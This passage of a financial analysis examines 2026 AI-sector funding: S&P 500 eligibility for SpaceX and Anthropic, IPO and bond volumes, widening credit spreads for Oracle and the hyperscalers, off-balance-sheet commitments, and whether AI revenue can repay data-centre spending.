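**S&P Dow Jones Indices**, which runs the S&P 500, refused to make exceptions for very large companies. On 4 June, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) kept three requirements for joining:

- The company's shares must have traded for at least 12 months.
- At least 10% of its shares must be tradable.
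- It must have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined.

SpaceX therefore cannot join the S&P 500 before June 2027, and Anthropic cannot join before November 2027. Both will also need to be profitable to join. S&P did relax the float rule for its broader total-market indices, which are meant to include nearly every US company.

More money follows S&P's indices than any other provider's, so the refusal postponed a large amount of automatic buying and the matching sales of other companies' shares. It may also make the eventual purchases larger, because S&P weights companies by their tradable shares and the newcomers should have more of those by then. S&P said it might spread out the adjustments when a very large lock-up ends.

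### Was there enough money?

Nicholas Colas, co-founder of DataTrek Research, wrote in early June that there was "plenty of capital available" for the year's IPOs and for share sales by companies that were already public. Ano Kuhanathan, head of corporate research at the credit insurer Allianz Trade, called the sales "a huge supply event" and expected a shock once the new companies were fully in the market. Both forecasts can be right, because Colas was writing about sales in 2026, while Kuhanathan was also worried about the shares that insiders would sell later.

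Colas was right about 2026. US share sales had passed $300bn by 22 July, compared with Wall Street forecasts of $200bn to $225bn for the whole year, according to figures from The Information that 鲍 reported. The forecasts may have been closer than this comparison suggests, because Goldman's $225bn covered only IPOs, while the $300bn seems to include sales by already listed companies.

Investors also had to pay for large deals that had drawn less attention in early June. SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, raised $26.5bn by selling American depositary receipts, certificates that let US investors trade a foreign company's shares. Azhar and Anand reported in mid-July that chip shares were having a difficult month as investors questioned how long the AI spending would last.

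In October and November, Meta, Oracle and Anthropic sold another $141bn of stock in public offerings. That takes the year's total above $400bn, even after subtracting the $40bn that Alphabet had not yet sold through its at-the-market programme, which the July count may have included.

SpaceX and Alphabet found buyers for their new shares, but SpaceX's fell below their offer price within eight weeks, and Alphabet's were 20% below theirs by the end of October. This doesn't prove that there were too many shares, since both companies had also reported very high spending, which could explain the falls.

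### The autumn sell-off and Anthropic's IPO

On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction.

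Meta and Oracle had sold $47.5bn of stock between them in the previous ten days, so the timing fits the argument about share supply. But Anthropic's public offer two weeks later raised $93.5bn without causing a similar fall. The Composite stood at 24,187 after another drop on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). That was only 0.5% lower than on 5 November.

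Investors may have sold other shares in advance to raise cash for Anthropic's IPO, in which case the IPO contributed to the earlier fall. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Green had predicted that investors would sell such shares, but doubts about AI spending would also have led them to sell. Figures on what Anthropic's buyers sold would help separate the two explanations.

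Demand for Anthropic's shares looked very strong. By 12 November, investors had ordered about six times the shares on offer, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (The Straits Times, 2026). By 16 November, orders were almost seven times the supply, according to *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) reported final orders of nearly $500bn for $81bn of shares. The multiple fell back to about six because Anthropic had enlarged the offer and raised the price.

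These orders were not binding and, like orders for bonds, overstated how much investors wanted to buy. The investor and writer Paul Kedrosky once ordered every share in Facebook's IPO. In *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth* (2026), he called such figures "almost meaningless" as a measure of demand. He gave the extreme example of Unitree, a Chinese robot maker. In its August IPO, individual investors ordered 5,526 times the shares available to them. Its shares fell 46% from their opening high within a week but were still worth almost four times the offer price.

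The money investors paid is better evidence. Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a price above its original range, less than two weeks after the worst day for technology shares in a year. This shows that investors still had money for a company they wanted to own.

Kuhanathan's warning is harder to judge because most of the extra supply had not reached the market by early December. Meta can start selling its $60bn of Class C shares in early 2027, and OpenAI may go public that year. The lock-up on Musk, SpaceX's largest shareholder, ends in June 2027, which is also the first month SpaceX could join the S&P 500. Index funds may have to buy SpaceX's shares just as Musk becomes free to sell his.

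## How much AI debt was sold in 2026, and did borrowing become dearer?

By October 2026, companies had sold more than $680bn of debt linked to AI computing that year, according to the Federal Reserve. Other published totals for the year range from $132bn to $599bn, mostly because some cover only the hyperscalers' bonds while others include chipmakers, data-centre developers and other borrowers.

Borrowing also became more expensive. Investors demanded much higher spreads from Oracle and, by September, higher spreads from hyperscalers generally. The average company's spread barely changed, but new loans cost more because government bond yields had risen.

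### What the hyperscalers sold

By early June 2026, hyperscalers had sold $159bn of bonds by Dealogic's count, about 50% more than in all of 2025. The asset manager Vanguard counted only $132bn, even though its figures run to 31 July, according to Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*.

Vanguard seems to have left out the bonds in euros, pounds, yen and other currencies that Dealogic included, which almost certainly explains the gap. By the end of July, the hyperscalers' large dollar sales were $20bn from Alphabet, $62bn from Amazon and $25bn each from Meta and Oracle, which add up to exactly Vanguard's $132bn.

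*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) lists each company's bond sales for the year. Brill runs investment-grade bond funds at Invesco, an asset manager that may own some of these bonds. The table also includes the $10bn of bonds that Oracle sold on 2 November, which his list omits.

| Company | Bonds sold by 8 June | Bonds sold by November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $67bn | $99bn | $32bn |
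| Alphabet | $52bn | $80bn | $28bn |
| Meta | $25bn | $25bn | none |
| Oracle | $25bn | $35bn | $10bn |
| Microsoft | none | none | none |
| Total | $169bn | $239bn | $70bn |

Alphabet's increase includes $25bn of dollar bonds and is consistent with the $28.7bn of notes it reported selling in the third quarter. Most of Amazon's increase came from its $25bn sale in July.

On these figures, the hyperscalers sold bonds less than half as fast after early June as before. Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were all raising money from shares by then, so they needed to borrow less. However, Brill may have missed other November sales as well as Oracle's. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives estimates for the five companies ranging from $228bn to $296bn.

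Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects more than $305bn for the full year. The Bank also counts SpaceX as a hyperscaler, and SpaceX planned to sell at least $20bn of bonds in June.

### Why the wider totals differ

Borrowers of all kinds worldwide had sold nearly $236bn of AI-related debt in 2026 by 31 May, four times as much as a year earlier, according to Morgan Stanley figures reported in Baltimore Star's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. The bank forecast more than $570bn for the full year. Reaching $570bn would take about $48bn a month for the rest of the year, close to the roughly $47bn a month sold through May.

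| Who counted | What the total includes | Period in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | Five hyperscalers' bonds, apparently in dollars only | To 31 July | $132bn |
| Dealogic | Five hyperscalers' bonds in all currencies | To early June | $159bn |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds | Full year, forecast | More than $305bn |
| Morgan Stanley | AI-related debt worldwide | To 31 May | $236bn |
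| Morgan Stanley | AI-related debt worldwide | Full year, forecast in June | More than $570bn |
| Unnamed market source | AI-related debt | Reported on 28 November | $599bn |
| Federal Reserve | Debt tied to advanced computing, without some private deals | To October | More than $680bn |

The Federal Reserve counted public bonds and bonds sold under Rule 144A, which lets large institutions buy and trade securities not registered with the regulator. It excluded private placements under Section 4(a)(2), which a company usually negotiates directly with a few investors. Its total is still the largest, so it probably defined AI debt more broadly than the others did. The $599bn estimate is harder to judge because EconoTimes did not say who made it.

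The totals in the table overlap, so adding them together would count the same bonds several times. Dealogic's count, Morgan Stanley's forecast, the $599bn estimate and the Federal Reserve's total add up to about $2tn, but all four include the $37bn of dollar bonds Amazon sold in March.

All of the totals also measure gross sales, which include new debt that replaces old debt, so companies' debts grew by less than the amount they sold. SpaceX planned to use most of its bond money to repay a bridge loan, and Nvidia was refinancing older bonds.

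The Federal Reserve also estimated that $1.1tn of public debt tied to advanced computing was outstanding in October (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). If this covers the same kinds of debt as the $680bn, about 60% of it was less than a year old, so most of these lenders have not yet seen how the borrowers cope with a bad year.

Reports give very different figures for AI's share of the bond market, too:

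- **8%** is the Bank of England's forecast of the hyperscalers' share of all investment-grade corporate bonds sold worldwide in 2026.
- **11%** is Vanguard's figure for the five hyperscalers' share of the US investment-grade market up to July.
- **31%** is the Federal Reserve's figure for all advanced-computing borrowers. It leaves out bonds sold by banks and other financial companies, which makes the rest of the market much smaller. The same share was below 6% in 2023.

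### What the debt totals leave out

A company can commit to large future payments without borrowing. Suppose a cloud company signs a 15-year lease, at $1bn a year, on a data centre that will open in two years. The company has promised to pay $15bn, but its balance sheet shows no debt for the lease until the building is ready.

The Bank of England put the potential exposure of six hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX) at just over $4tn. This includes debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the Bank did not present the $4tn as a loss.

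The Federal Reserve found more than $3tn of such commitments at a different group of companies, which has Broadcom and Nvidia in place of SpaceX. That figure excludes about $800bn of ordinary debt. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) says the seven companies' debt had passed $800bn by the end of June, but Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that he expected it to pass that level before the end of the year.

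The Federal Reserve did not publish a breakdown by company. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings for mid-2026:

| Type of commitment | Total | Largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | $1.14tn | Microsoft, $329bn |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93tn | Alphabet, $707bn |
| Guarantees for other companies | $0.12tn | Alphabet, $51bn |
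| Total | $3.18tn | |

Most of the money is for things the companies have agreed to rent or buy for their own use. Much of it will later appear as capital expenditure or rent, so it is more like a bill for future data centres than a hidden loan. But these contracts are hard to cancel. Under a take-or-pay contract, for example, the buyer must pay even if it no longer wants the chips or electricity.

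Leases have grown especially fast. Moody's found that the five hyperscalers had $662bn of data-centre leases that had not yet started at the end of 2025, equal to 113% of their adjusted debt, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' total for mid-2026 is about 70% higher, but it covers two more companies.

Guarantees are the smallest part, but they could be the most dangerous in a downturn because they fall due when another company fails. They have also grown since June. On 17 August, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105bn for a data-centre campus that SB Energy is developing in Ohio. Nvidia would have to pay if a tenant became insolvent or stopped paying, and the limit falls over 20 years. By the end of September, Alphabet's guarantees and similar promises had reached $98.5bn, according to Rijo. These two changes alone would more than double the total in the table.

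Rijo put Alphabet's total commitments at $1.08tn. Leases that have not started and purchase commitments make up $1.05tn of that. Adding the $98.5bn of guarantees to the $1.05tn would give $1.15tn, so Rijo's total probably excludes most of the guarantees.

These totals overstate the present value of what the companies owe. At a discount rate of 5%, the $15bn of rent in the example above is worth about $9.4bn today. Some items also overlap. Meta owes rent on its Louisiana data centre and has also guaranteed the building's value, and the totals count both amounts in full. The same chip can appear in a cloud company's order from Nvidia and in Nvidia's order from its suppliers.

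For a similar reason, adding the $4tn to the $680bn of debt sales would count some money twice. The developer in the example might borrow $8bn to build the data centre and repay it from the $15bn of rent. Adding the two would give $23bn, although the tenant pays only $15bn.

### How the price of borrowing changed after June

| Date in 2026 | Price |
|---|---|
| Early February | Spreads of 63 basis points on Alphabet's new ten-year bonds and 145 on Oracle's |
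| 15 June | Average investment-grade spread of 73 basis points |
| 7 July | Amazon offers 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest new bonds |
| Mid-September | Default insurance has become dearer for hyperscalers but not for banks |
| 2 November | Spread of 310 basis points on Oracle's new ten-year bonds |
| 25 November | Default insurance on Oracle costs a record 377 basis points a year |
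| 30 November | Average investment-grade spread in the high 70s |

Amazon's July bond sale was an early sign that investors wanted higher yields. Amazon could easily afford to pay more, but it was offering a discount only a month after its record sale in Canada, despite having one of the highest credit ratings of any company.

By September the bond market had become "a tale of two markets", John Queen, a bond fund manager at Capital Group, said in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. Spreads were still very low for most investment-grade companies, but some bonds from hyperscalers and similar companies rated AA or A traded like BBB or even BB bonds. BB is a high-yield rating, so investors were treating a few of these borrowers as much riskier than the rating agencies did.

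Oracle's November sale shows how much the price had changed for a weaker borrower. Its interest rate has two parts, the yield on government bonds and Oracle's own spread:

| Oracle's 20-year bonds | February | November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bond yield | 4.85% | 5.30% | 0.45 points |
| Spread | 1.70% | 3.35% | 1.65 points |
| Interest rate | 6.55% | 8.65% | 2.10 points |

Almost four-fifths of the increase came from Oracle's wider spread. For a typical investment-grade company, most of the increase came from higher government yields. Such a company's spread rose by about five basis points between mid-June and the end of November, while the ten-year government yield, judging by Alphabet's and Oracle's bonds, rose by about 0.7 percentage points between February and November. On a $1bn ten-year loan, the wider spread adds about $0.5m to annual interest and the higher government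 yield adds about $7m.

### Were there too many bonds, or did lenders fear default?

Both could have raised the hyperscalers' spreads. If companies sell more bonds than the keenest investors have room for, they have to offer higher yields to attract others, even if every borrower is sure to repay. Lenders also want higher yields when they think default has become more likely. For example, if the chance of default rises from 0.1% to 0.5% a year and lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, they need another 24 basis points of yield to cover the added expected loss.

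Morgan Stanley favoured the first explanation in June, saying that the economy was strong and that bond prices were "mostly driven by supply expectations". Some of the clearest evidence for this comes from Canada, where spreads on Canadian companies' bonds rose by up to three basis points after Amazon's sale, although the sale had not made those companies any less likely to repay.

Queen expected companies to keep selling debt whatever the interest rate. A company that expects AI to return 30% or more a year has little reason to care about paying another half a percentage point. An extra percentage point of interest on all of Amazon's 2026 bonds would cost about $1bn a year, or 0.5% of its planned capital expenditure. Investors who expect more bonds at better prices have a reason to wait, and Brill wrote that Invesco was keeping cash ready to buy them.

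Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, argued in September that lenders had become more worried about default and that the market was "repricing" the hyperscalers' ability to repay. He cited credit default swaps, which insure debt. Their price had risen for hyperscalers but stayed steady for banks, even though banks sell more bonds than any other industry.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Banks have sold large amounts of bonds for decades, so investors already have room for them in their portfolios, whereas the hyperscalers' sales have grown enormously in two years. A sudden increase in the supply of bonds can also raise the price of default insurance. A fund or bank that holds more Amazon bonds than it would like may buy protection to reduce its risk, which pushes up the price even if nobody thinks Amazon is in trouble.

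Oracle is a better test, and most of the evidence points to default risk:

- **Amount sold.** Amazon sold almost three times as many bonds as Oracle in 2026. If supply were the main cause, Amazon's spreads should have risen more, but Oracle's rose to the level of high-yield debt.
- **Length of the bonds.** Oracle's spreads rose by 145 basis points on three-year bonds and 165 on 20-year bonds. A glut of long bonds should have affected the long ones far more. Such a large rise on the shortest bonds suggests that lenders were worried about the next few years.
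- **Bonds compared with insurance.** Oracle's new five-year bonds had a spread of 275 basis points on 2 November, and ten days later insurance against default cost about 300. If investors had simply had too many Oracle bonds, the spread on the bonds should have been well above the price of insurance.

Lenders' new conditions also suggest that they feared losses. Brill found that investors wanted faster repayment, finished buildings instead of construction sites, stronger leases and more collateral. Collateral matters mainly to investors who think the borrower might not pay, while those who simply had too many bonds would ask for a higher yield.

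The case for higher default risk is much weaker for Amazon and Alphabet. The hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365bn since the end of 2024, according to Brill, but their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by almost as much, $323bn. Ally Betancourt, a credit strategist at J.P. Morgan Private Bank, also thought fears about credit quality might be exaggerated, because much of the borrowing was by companies with little debt and rising profits.

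But Brill's measure of earnings leaves out the cost of building data centres, which these companies are borrowing to cover. He expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to about minus $200bn in 2027 and to turn positive again by 2029. That forecast fits both explanations, because the companies would have to sell many more bonds and would owe much more.

Microsoft's spreads could help show whether Amazon's extra borrowing cost comes from investors' fear of AI spending or from the number of bonds Amazon has sold. Microsoft has sold no bonds in 2026 but is spending heavily on data centres. If its spreads rose along with Amazon's, fear of AI spending would be the more likely cause. If they stayed low, the cause would probably be the number of bonds Amazon had sold.

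### Did AI borrowing make other companies pay more?

The extra supply of AI debt raised other companies' spreads very little. Brill wrote at the end of November that it had not affected the wider market. The average investment-grade spread was only about five basis points higher than in June, and the AI companies' own bonds may explain the whole increase. If those bonds made up a tenth of the market and their spreads rose by 50 basis points, the average would rise by five even if no other company paid more.

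Most other companies could still sell bonds despite the hyperscalers' borrowing. US companies sold $1.9tn of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, 29.8% more than a year earlier. Vanguard's figures imply that the hyperscalers sold only about a ninth of the investment-grade bonds.

The Federal Reserve's November report found that spreads had widened a little since the spring on high-yield bonds, which riskier companies sell, but had hardly moved on investment-grade bonds, according to 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Yicai. AI borrowing may have contributed, since data-centre developers and CoreWeave sell high-yield bonds, but so might worries about the economy or higher interest rates.

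Spreads may have stayed low partly because AI spending also helps many other borrowers, which could hide some of the upward pressure from so many new bonds. Banks earn fees from the deals, utilities sell more electricity and industrial companies sell equipment, so investors may accept lower spreads from them than they would without the buildout. Brill warned in September that nobody really knew how creditworthy these companies would look without that business.

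AI borrowing could also have raised costs without widening spreads. If an insurer sells government bonds to buy Amazon's, government yields rise, and every company that borrows pays more. This effect is probably small, because the US government's debt is many times larger than all the AI debt sold in 2026, and investors had other reasons to demand higher yields, such as the strong job figures in June.

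## Will AI earn enough to pay investors back?

AI companies' revenue grew faster in 2026 than most forecasters expected, and Anthropic's revenue nearly covered its operating costs. But investors need that growth to continue for years. On the assumptions below, $700bn of spending, roughly what the largest companies planned for 2026, has to generate about $220bn of revenue a year. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue at a rate of about $100bn a year.

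### How the industry could build too much

The argument that companies will overbuild has four steps:

1. Companies spend the money first. They order chips and sign leases years before they know how much computing customers will want.
2. Revenue has to arrive while the chips are still worth renting. A chip that sits idle for a year loses value without earning anything.
3. Rivals build for the same customers. Suppose customers will want 100 units of computing in two years, and four companies each expect to win 40 of them. Each company's plan may look reasonable, but together they build 160 units, and at least 60 have no customer.
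4. Prices fall. The owners have already paid for the chips, so they gain from any price that covers electricity and other running costs. Even companies with plenty of customers then earn less than they planned.

A company can sensibly choose to risk building too much, because if it holds back, it may permanently lose customers to its rivals.

### How much revenue would $700bn of spending need?

The answer depends on these assumptions:

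- Two-thirds of the money, $467bn, buys chips and servers. The rest, $233bn, pays for buildings and power. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, gives a similar split for Microsoft.
- The chips earn money for five years and the buildings for 20.
- Electricity, staff and maintenance cost $70bn a year.
- Investors require a return of 10% a year.
- Revenue starts at once and stays the same each year.

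Companies recover the cost of the chips much as a borrower repays a mortgage, in equal yearly payments that cover the original sum and a return on the outstanding balance. Each payment is $467bn × 0.10 ÷ (1 – 1.10⁻⁵), or $123bn. The same formula gives $27bn for the buildings, and running costs bring the total to $220bn a year.

| Working life of the chips | To recover the chips | To recover the buildings | Running costs | Revenue needed each year |
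|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $188bn | $27bn | $70bn | $285bn |
| 4 years | $147bn | $27bn | $70bn | $244bn |
| 5 years | $123bn | $27bn | $70bn | $220bn |
| 6 years | $107bn | $27bn | $70bn | $204bn |
| 8 years | $87bn | $27bn | $70bn | $184bn |

Chips that last three years instead of six raise the bill by $81bn a year. The return investors require matters less. With five-year chips, a 5% return would require about $197bn of revenue a year, and a 15% return about $246bn.

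Delays are expensive too. If the chips sat idle for the first of their five years, perhaps because the building had no electricity, they would have to bring in $162bn in each of the other four years instead of $123bn.

The $220bn pays for only one year of building. If companies spent $700bn a year for five years, they would need about $1.1tn of yearly revenue from the data centres they built by the end of the fifth year.

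In the same example, a glut could push prices down by about two-thirds before it made sense for the owners to switch any machines off, because they need $220bn to satisfy investors but only $70bn to keep the machines running.

Some of the revenue will come from outside the AI industry. Meta uses its data centres mainly for its own apps and advertising, and the extra revenue from better advertising can repay their cost. Amazon also rents computing to shops and banks that use little AI.

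### How long do the chips last?

Chips often keep working after they stop being competitive. If a new chip does twice as much work for the same total cost, customers will pay only about half as much to rent the old one. Its owner can move it to easier jobs, such as running small models, but it will probably earn less.

Companies choose how many years to spread the cost of their chips and servers over, within limits that auditors accept. Amazon spreads the cost of its servers over five years, the shortest period among the cloud companies, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. CoreWeave uses six years. For $467bn of chips, the annual cost is $93bn over five years and $78bn over six, so the longer estimate raises reported profit by about $15bn a year without bringing in any cash.

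If a company overestimates how long its chips will last, it records too little of their cost at first and has to record the rest later, when the chips may already be earning less. The rents customers pay for three- and four-year-old chips are better evidence of how long chips last than anything in the accounts. Few of the chips ordered in 2026 will be that old before 2029.

### Did Anthropic make the profit it forecast?

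Much of the optimism in June came from Anthropic's forecast of $10.9bn in second-quarter revenue and a $559m operating profit, its first, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). Anthropic beat both figures, as its IPO prospectus later showed, but made an operating loss again in the third quarter.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter, forecast | Second quarter, actual | Third quarter |
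|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.8bn | $10.9bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Operating profit | –$1.7bn | $0.6bn | $1.0bn | –$0.6bn |
| Adjusted operating profit | about –$0.6bn | | about $2.2bn | about $2.6bn |

The actual figures for the second and third quarters come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The first-quarter profit figures are the half-year totals from *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of press reports on the prospectus, minus the second-quarter figures.

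The adjusted figures leave out share-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations to charity. Matching the donations cost $2bn in the third quarter, and without that expense Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn. But share-based pay is a recurring cost to investors because it dilutes their stakes.

Anthropic also reported a much larger net loss of $104bn for the first nine months of 2026. Most of this was a non-cash accounting charge on notes that convert into Anthropic shares. The charge arose because the shares owed to noteholders became more valuable as the company's valuation rose. The operating figures are therefore a better guide to whether the business is viable.

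Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on computing it had bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals. Its adjusted profit margin fell from 19% to 15%. Competition was also lowering prices already, even though computing was still scarce. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600m compared with the second quarter, Nolan reported.

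Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', and expected growth to pick up again. That explanation is plausible, because models six months old or less produced more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in charts*. The same figure means that Anthropic can't stop paying to train new models and rely on revenue from old ones.

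Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4bn, mostly on computing. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The long-term contracts should lower its costs, but they keep it from buying less if demand is lower than expected.

Anthropic would need to make much more profit than it does now to justify its valuation. Fortune (2026) calculated in August that, at a valuation of $2tn, Anthropic would need $59bn to $79bn of annual profit for its price-to-earnings ratio to match the Nasdaq 100 average. At its IPO valuation of $1.5tn, the same method gives about $44bn to $60bn. Anthropic's adjusted profit was running at about $10bn a year.

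### How fast did revenue grow elsewhere?

OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100bn of annualised revenue by July, according to an Epoch AI count cited in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Annualised revenue scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so it overstates what a growing company has earned over the past 12 months. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected only $90bn by the end of 2026.

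Todd, a writer on AI, had predicted that the leading AI companies would reach $225bn in revenue by the end of the year, though in October he thought this might be too high. His prediction is close to the $220bn in the worked example, but OpenAI and Anthropic pass only part of their revenue on to the companies that own the data centres.

Adding their sales to those of the cloud companies would count some money twice. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Google $60 of it for computing, the two companies together report $160 of revenue, but only $100 came from the customer.

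Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in the third quarter, partly because it sold complete TPU systems, which Google called "a meaningful contributor" to growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Customers pay for these systems once, whereas they pay for rented computing every month. Google said its cloud platform still produced the vast majority of revenue and grew strongly even without the system sales.

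Gerut reported that Google Cloud's operating margin was 36.2%. SemiAnalysis cautioned that the unit's margins look better than they should because its accounts leave out what Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, spends on training models.

The worked example gives a rough test of whether this growth is enough: each dollar of spending needs about 31 cents of yearly revenue. Google Cloud's annualised revenue rose by about $62bn in a year, which would justify almost $200bn of spending, close to Alphabet's whole plan for 2026. The test is generous because it counts revenue from machines Google sold but leaves out the costs of building and selling them. It is also strict, because Google earned the third-quarter revenue largely from data centres it had paid for earlier, when it was spending less.

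### How much of the revenue was investors' money?

Critics have argued that the cloud business depends on bills that AI companies pay with investors' money. The accounts of the two largest AI companies give a rough measure:

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Part of costs that revenue did not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | $34.0bn | 62% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about $4.6bn | more than $12.6bn | about 63% |
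| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2bn | $34.5bn | 4% |

OpenAI's figures come from leaked accounts reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic's figures for 2025 come from 程 (2026), *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. Some of the costs are not paid in cash, so the gaps overstate how much of investors' money the companies used.

Anthropic's improvement is the best evidence against the critics. It had raised $141bn by its first public prospectus and still had $131bn, according to Mowshowitz, so it had used only about $10bn of investors' money. In 2026 its customers were paying for nearly all of its computing.

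OpenAI, by contrast, reportedly paid Microsoft $17.2bn in 2025, more than its revenue, so at least $4bn of that must have come from investors or savings. The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $45bn on servers in 2026. Its customers may now cover more of the bill, but OpenAI has not published accounts for 2026.

MZ (2026), a blogger who used to sell contracts for Microsoft's Azure cloud service and still owns Microsoft shares, worked out how much this matters to each cloud company:

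- Microsoft recorded $24.1bn of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, or 11.2% of its cloud revenue. OpenAI supplied between 20% and 46% of the growth.
- Google Cloud may depend on AI companies for 27% of its 2026 revenue, according to UBS estimates reported in the press. They would then account for about 40% to 53% of its growth.
- Amazon's figures are too uncertain to say much, partly because its largest AI contracts have produced little revenue so far.

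Critics had attributed 69% of the growth in Microsoft's main cloud division to OpenAI. MZ found that they had counted OpenAI's whole 2025 bill as new revenue, although OpenAI had already spent billions with Microsoft in 2024.

If investors paid for 62% of OpenAI's costs in 2026, as in 2025, about $15bn of Microsoft's cloud revenue, only 7% of the total, came from those investors. Google Cloud relies more on AI companies than Microsoft does, but its biggest AI customer is probably Anthropic, which pays mostly from sales. Google therefore risks losing a very large customer, but it is less exposed than Microsoft to a customer that can pay only while investors keep supplying money.

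Some of Anthropic's customers may also have been spending investors' money. 程 reported that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor, then a young venture-funded company, and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Both also offer rival models. Many of Anthropic's other large customers have no long-term contract.

Cloud providers depend on AI companies much more for contracted future revenue than for current revenue. By the spring, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the $2tn in future spending that customers had promised Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to The Information. These promises are weak evidence of demand today because most of the spending comes late in the contracts. MZ estimated that payments on a typical new Amazon contract might grow by 61% a year. At that rate, a customer with a ten-year contract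 worth $100bn would pay only about $0.5bn in the first year.

The customers may never spend the full amount, either. In late 2025, Microsoft added "potential renegotiation of commitments" to the list of uncertainties about its contracted revenue. MZ, who used to negotiate such deals, thought renegotiation was more likely than default.

### How does the buildout compare with railways and telecoms?

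| | US railways, 1850s | US telecoms, late 1990s | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending compared with the US economy | about 2% on average | a little over 1% at the peak | about 2% for four companies |
| Who borrowed | Railway companies, many of them from British investors | New and established phone and cable companies | Mostly very profitable companies, plus weaker ones such as Oracle and CoreWeave |
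| What failed | Several railways after the panic of 1857 | Global Crossing and WorldCom in 2002, among many others | No large borrower by early December |
| What lasted | Track, bridges and land | Fibre-optic cable | Buildings and power supplies, and the chips for perhaps five years |

*Wall Street Is Rushing to Fund the AI Bonanza* ranks the four companies' $670bn above the railway expansion of the 1850s as a share of the economy, but it gives no source, and by a rough estimate the two are about equal. The American railway network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to about 30,600 in 1860. At $35,000 to $40,000 a mile, the new lines cost $76m to $86m a year, or 2.0% to 2.3% of an economy that averaged about $3.7bn a year. In 2026, $670bn is about 2.1% of a US economy of roughly $32tn.

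The Journal's claim is therefore plausible, but the gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the old figures. The Journal also compares one very heavy year of AI spending with a ten-year average for the railways, which probably spent more than 2% in their busiest years. But the $670bn leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and CoreWeave.

The railways carried a lot of traffic but still disappointed many investors. Companies built competing lines and borrowed against income they hoped to earn. When credit became scarce in 1857, some could not pay their lenders. The Erie Railroad, one of the largest, went bankrupt in 1859. Reorganised companies kept running trains on the track, and farmers and manufacturers got cheaper transport.

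The telecoms boom fits the overbuilding argument better. Executives said internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Many companies laid cable along the same routes, and better equipment let each fibre carry far more data, so capacity grew even faster than the companies had planned. Equipment makers such as Lucent also lent money to their customers, as some chipmakers do now. Prices collapsed, and much of the fibre lay unused for years until streaming and cloud computing created demand for it.

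Telecoms companies built for traffic that did not arrive in time. By contrast, forecasts of AI revenue have so far been too low, and OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' estimate five months early.

But AI investors have less time to wait for demand. Fibre from 1999 still worked in 2009, so a later owner could buy it cheaply and use it. In the worked example, two-thirds of the money buys chips, which would be near the end of their useful lives if demand came five years late. Only the buildings and power supplies would stay useful, as track and cable did.

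### Is there too much computing already?

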